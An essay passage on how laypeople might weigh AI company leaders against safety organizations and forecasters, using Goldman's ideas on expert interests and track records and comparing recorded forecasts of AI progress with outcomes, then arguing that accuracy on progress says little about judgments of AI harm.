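Goldman thinks that evidence of experts' interests can justify trusting one over another, at least when only one of them has something to gain. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If both kinds of sponsor studied equally good drugs, and 38% of the drugs deserved an unfavourable verdict, then the company-sponsored research identified at most 13% of the bad drugs, and a favourable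 report was only about 1.15 times as likely for a good drug as for a bad one. But companies may have paid mainly for research on their most promising drugs, so the gap could partly or wholly reflect real differences between the drugs.

AI companies and safety organizations both have something to gain. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts they might ask for a second opinion share it.

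A listener who rejects both experts as biased must rely on their own judgment, which may be no better. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, which is a reason to trust experts less but doesn't make a novice's judgment any more reliable.

Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence available to a layperson. In 2000, only specialists could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check. Anyone can likewise check forecasts of AI progress once their dates have passed, and people have now checked many of them.

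### Track records on AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. According to Todd, you would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

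The largest errors were about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress.

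Anyone who had ignored company leaders because of their interests would therefore have made worse forecasts. The reader who compared AI executives to tobacco executives recommended outside experts and forecasters, but those groups expected too little progress. The leaders' forecasts did lean toward fast progress, which suited them because investors like to hear about it. But a bias of known size is easy to correct, and Todd's rule of thumb does this by allowing extra time.

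Todd has argued for fast progress himself, so this result suits him, although he also reports that his own forecasts were mostly too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which reports on a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, supports his comparison of experts with superforecasters. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI then made on four tests, and specialists had given it 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

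AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is less favorable to company leaders. By September 2026, the site had settled five prominent predictions about AI and marked four as missed, including forecasts for 2025 by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk.

The two assessments can both be right because they treat lateness differently. The site marks a prediction as missed even if it comes true a year after its deadline. Todd considers how far off each forecast was. A leader who expected something in 2025 that happened in 2026 was one year out, whereas the researchers who expected a major mathematical result in 2054 were 28 years out. We also can't conclude much about leaders in general from only five predictions, chosen because they were prominent.

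A better objection is that the leaders may have been lucky. People who always predict fast progress will look perceptive whenever progress is fast, and the past 18 months are only one test. In the 2022 tournament, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, but their green technology forecasts were less accurate. The median specialist expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate.

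To show that company leaders have insight and not just optimism, someone would have to check whether they also knew where AI would progress slowly.

### Why good forecasts of progress don't settle judgments of harm

Company leaders know how much computing power they have bought and how well their unreleased models perform. This knowledge helps them forecast what AI will be able to do next year, but it is much less useful for predicting whether criminals will misuse AI, whether governments will respond in time or whether a society can recover from the damage.

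The leaders' interests also affect the two kinds of judgment differently. A company benefits when investors believe that progress will be fast, and progress over the past 18 months was fast, so the belief that served the leaders was also roughly true. The same company may benefit when the public believes that its products are safe, and if its products are dangerous, that belief is false. None of the forecasts that Todd checked tested a case where the company's interests favoured a false belief.

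The organizers of the 2022 tournament compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of various long-term risks to humanity. All the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest, so their record gives little reason to prefer either a high or a low estimate.

A similar question arises about AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that researchers still need to learn how much worse these systems do on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if a particular event occurred. Many questions about AI risk take this form, for example what would happen if companies built a certain system or governments passed a certain law.

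Waiting to see whether catastrophes happen won't produce a useful track record either. Suppose one expert gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 0.1%. If none occurs, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second expert is 0.999 / 0.8, or about 1.25. A listener who had trusted them equally should then put the chance that the second was right at 56%. If a catastrophe did occur, the ratio in favour of the first expert would be 200, but the evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

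Forecasts of smaller, more frequent harms, such as losses from AI-assisted fraud, would test experts sooner. They would show whether company staff underestimate damage and whether safety researchers overestimate it, though someone who predicts fraud well might still be wrong about losing control of AI.

An expert's record of forecasting AI progress is relevant to their risk rating when the rating depends on such a forecast. An expert who thought a catastrophe before 2040 was unlikely because AI would advance slowly has a reason to raise their estimate, now that AI has advanced much faster. The faster progress gives no such reason to an expert who had predicted it and expected safeguards to prevent a catastrophe.
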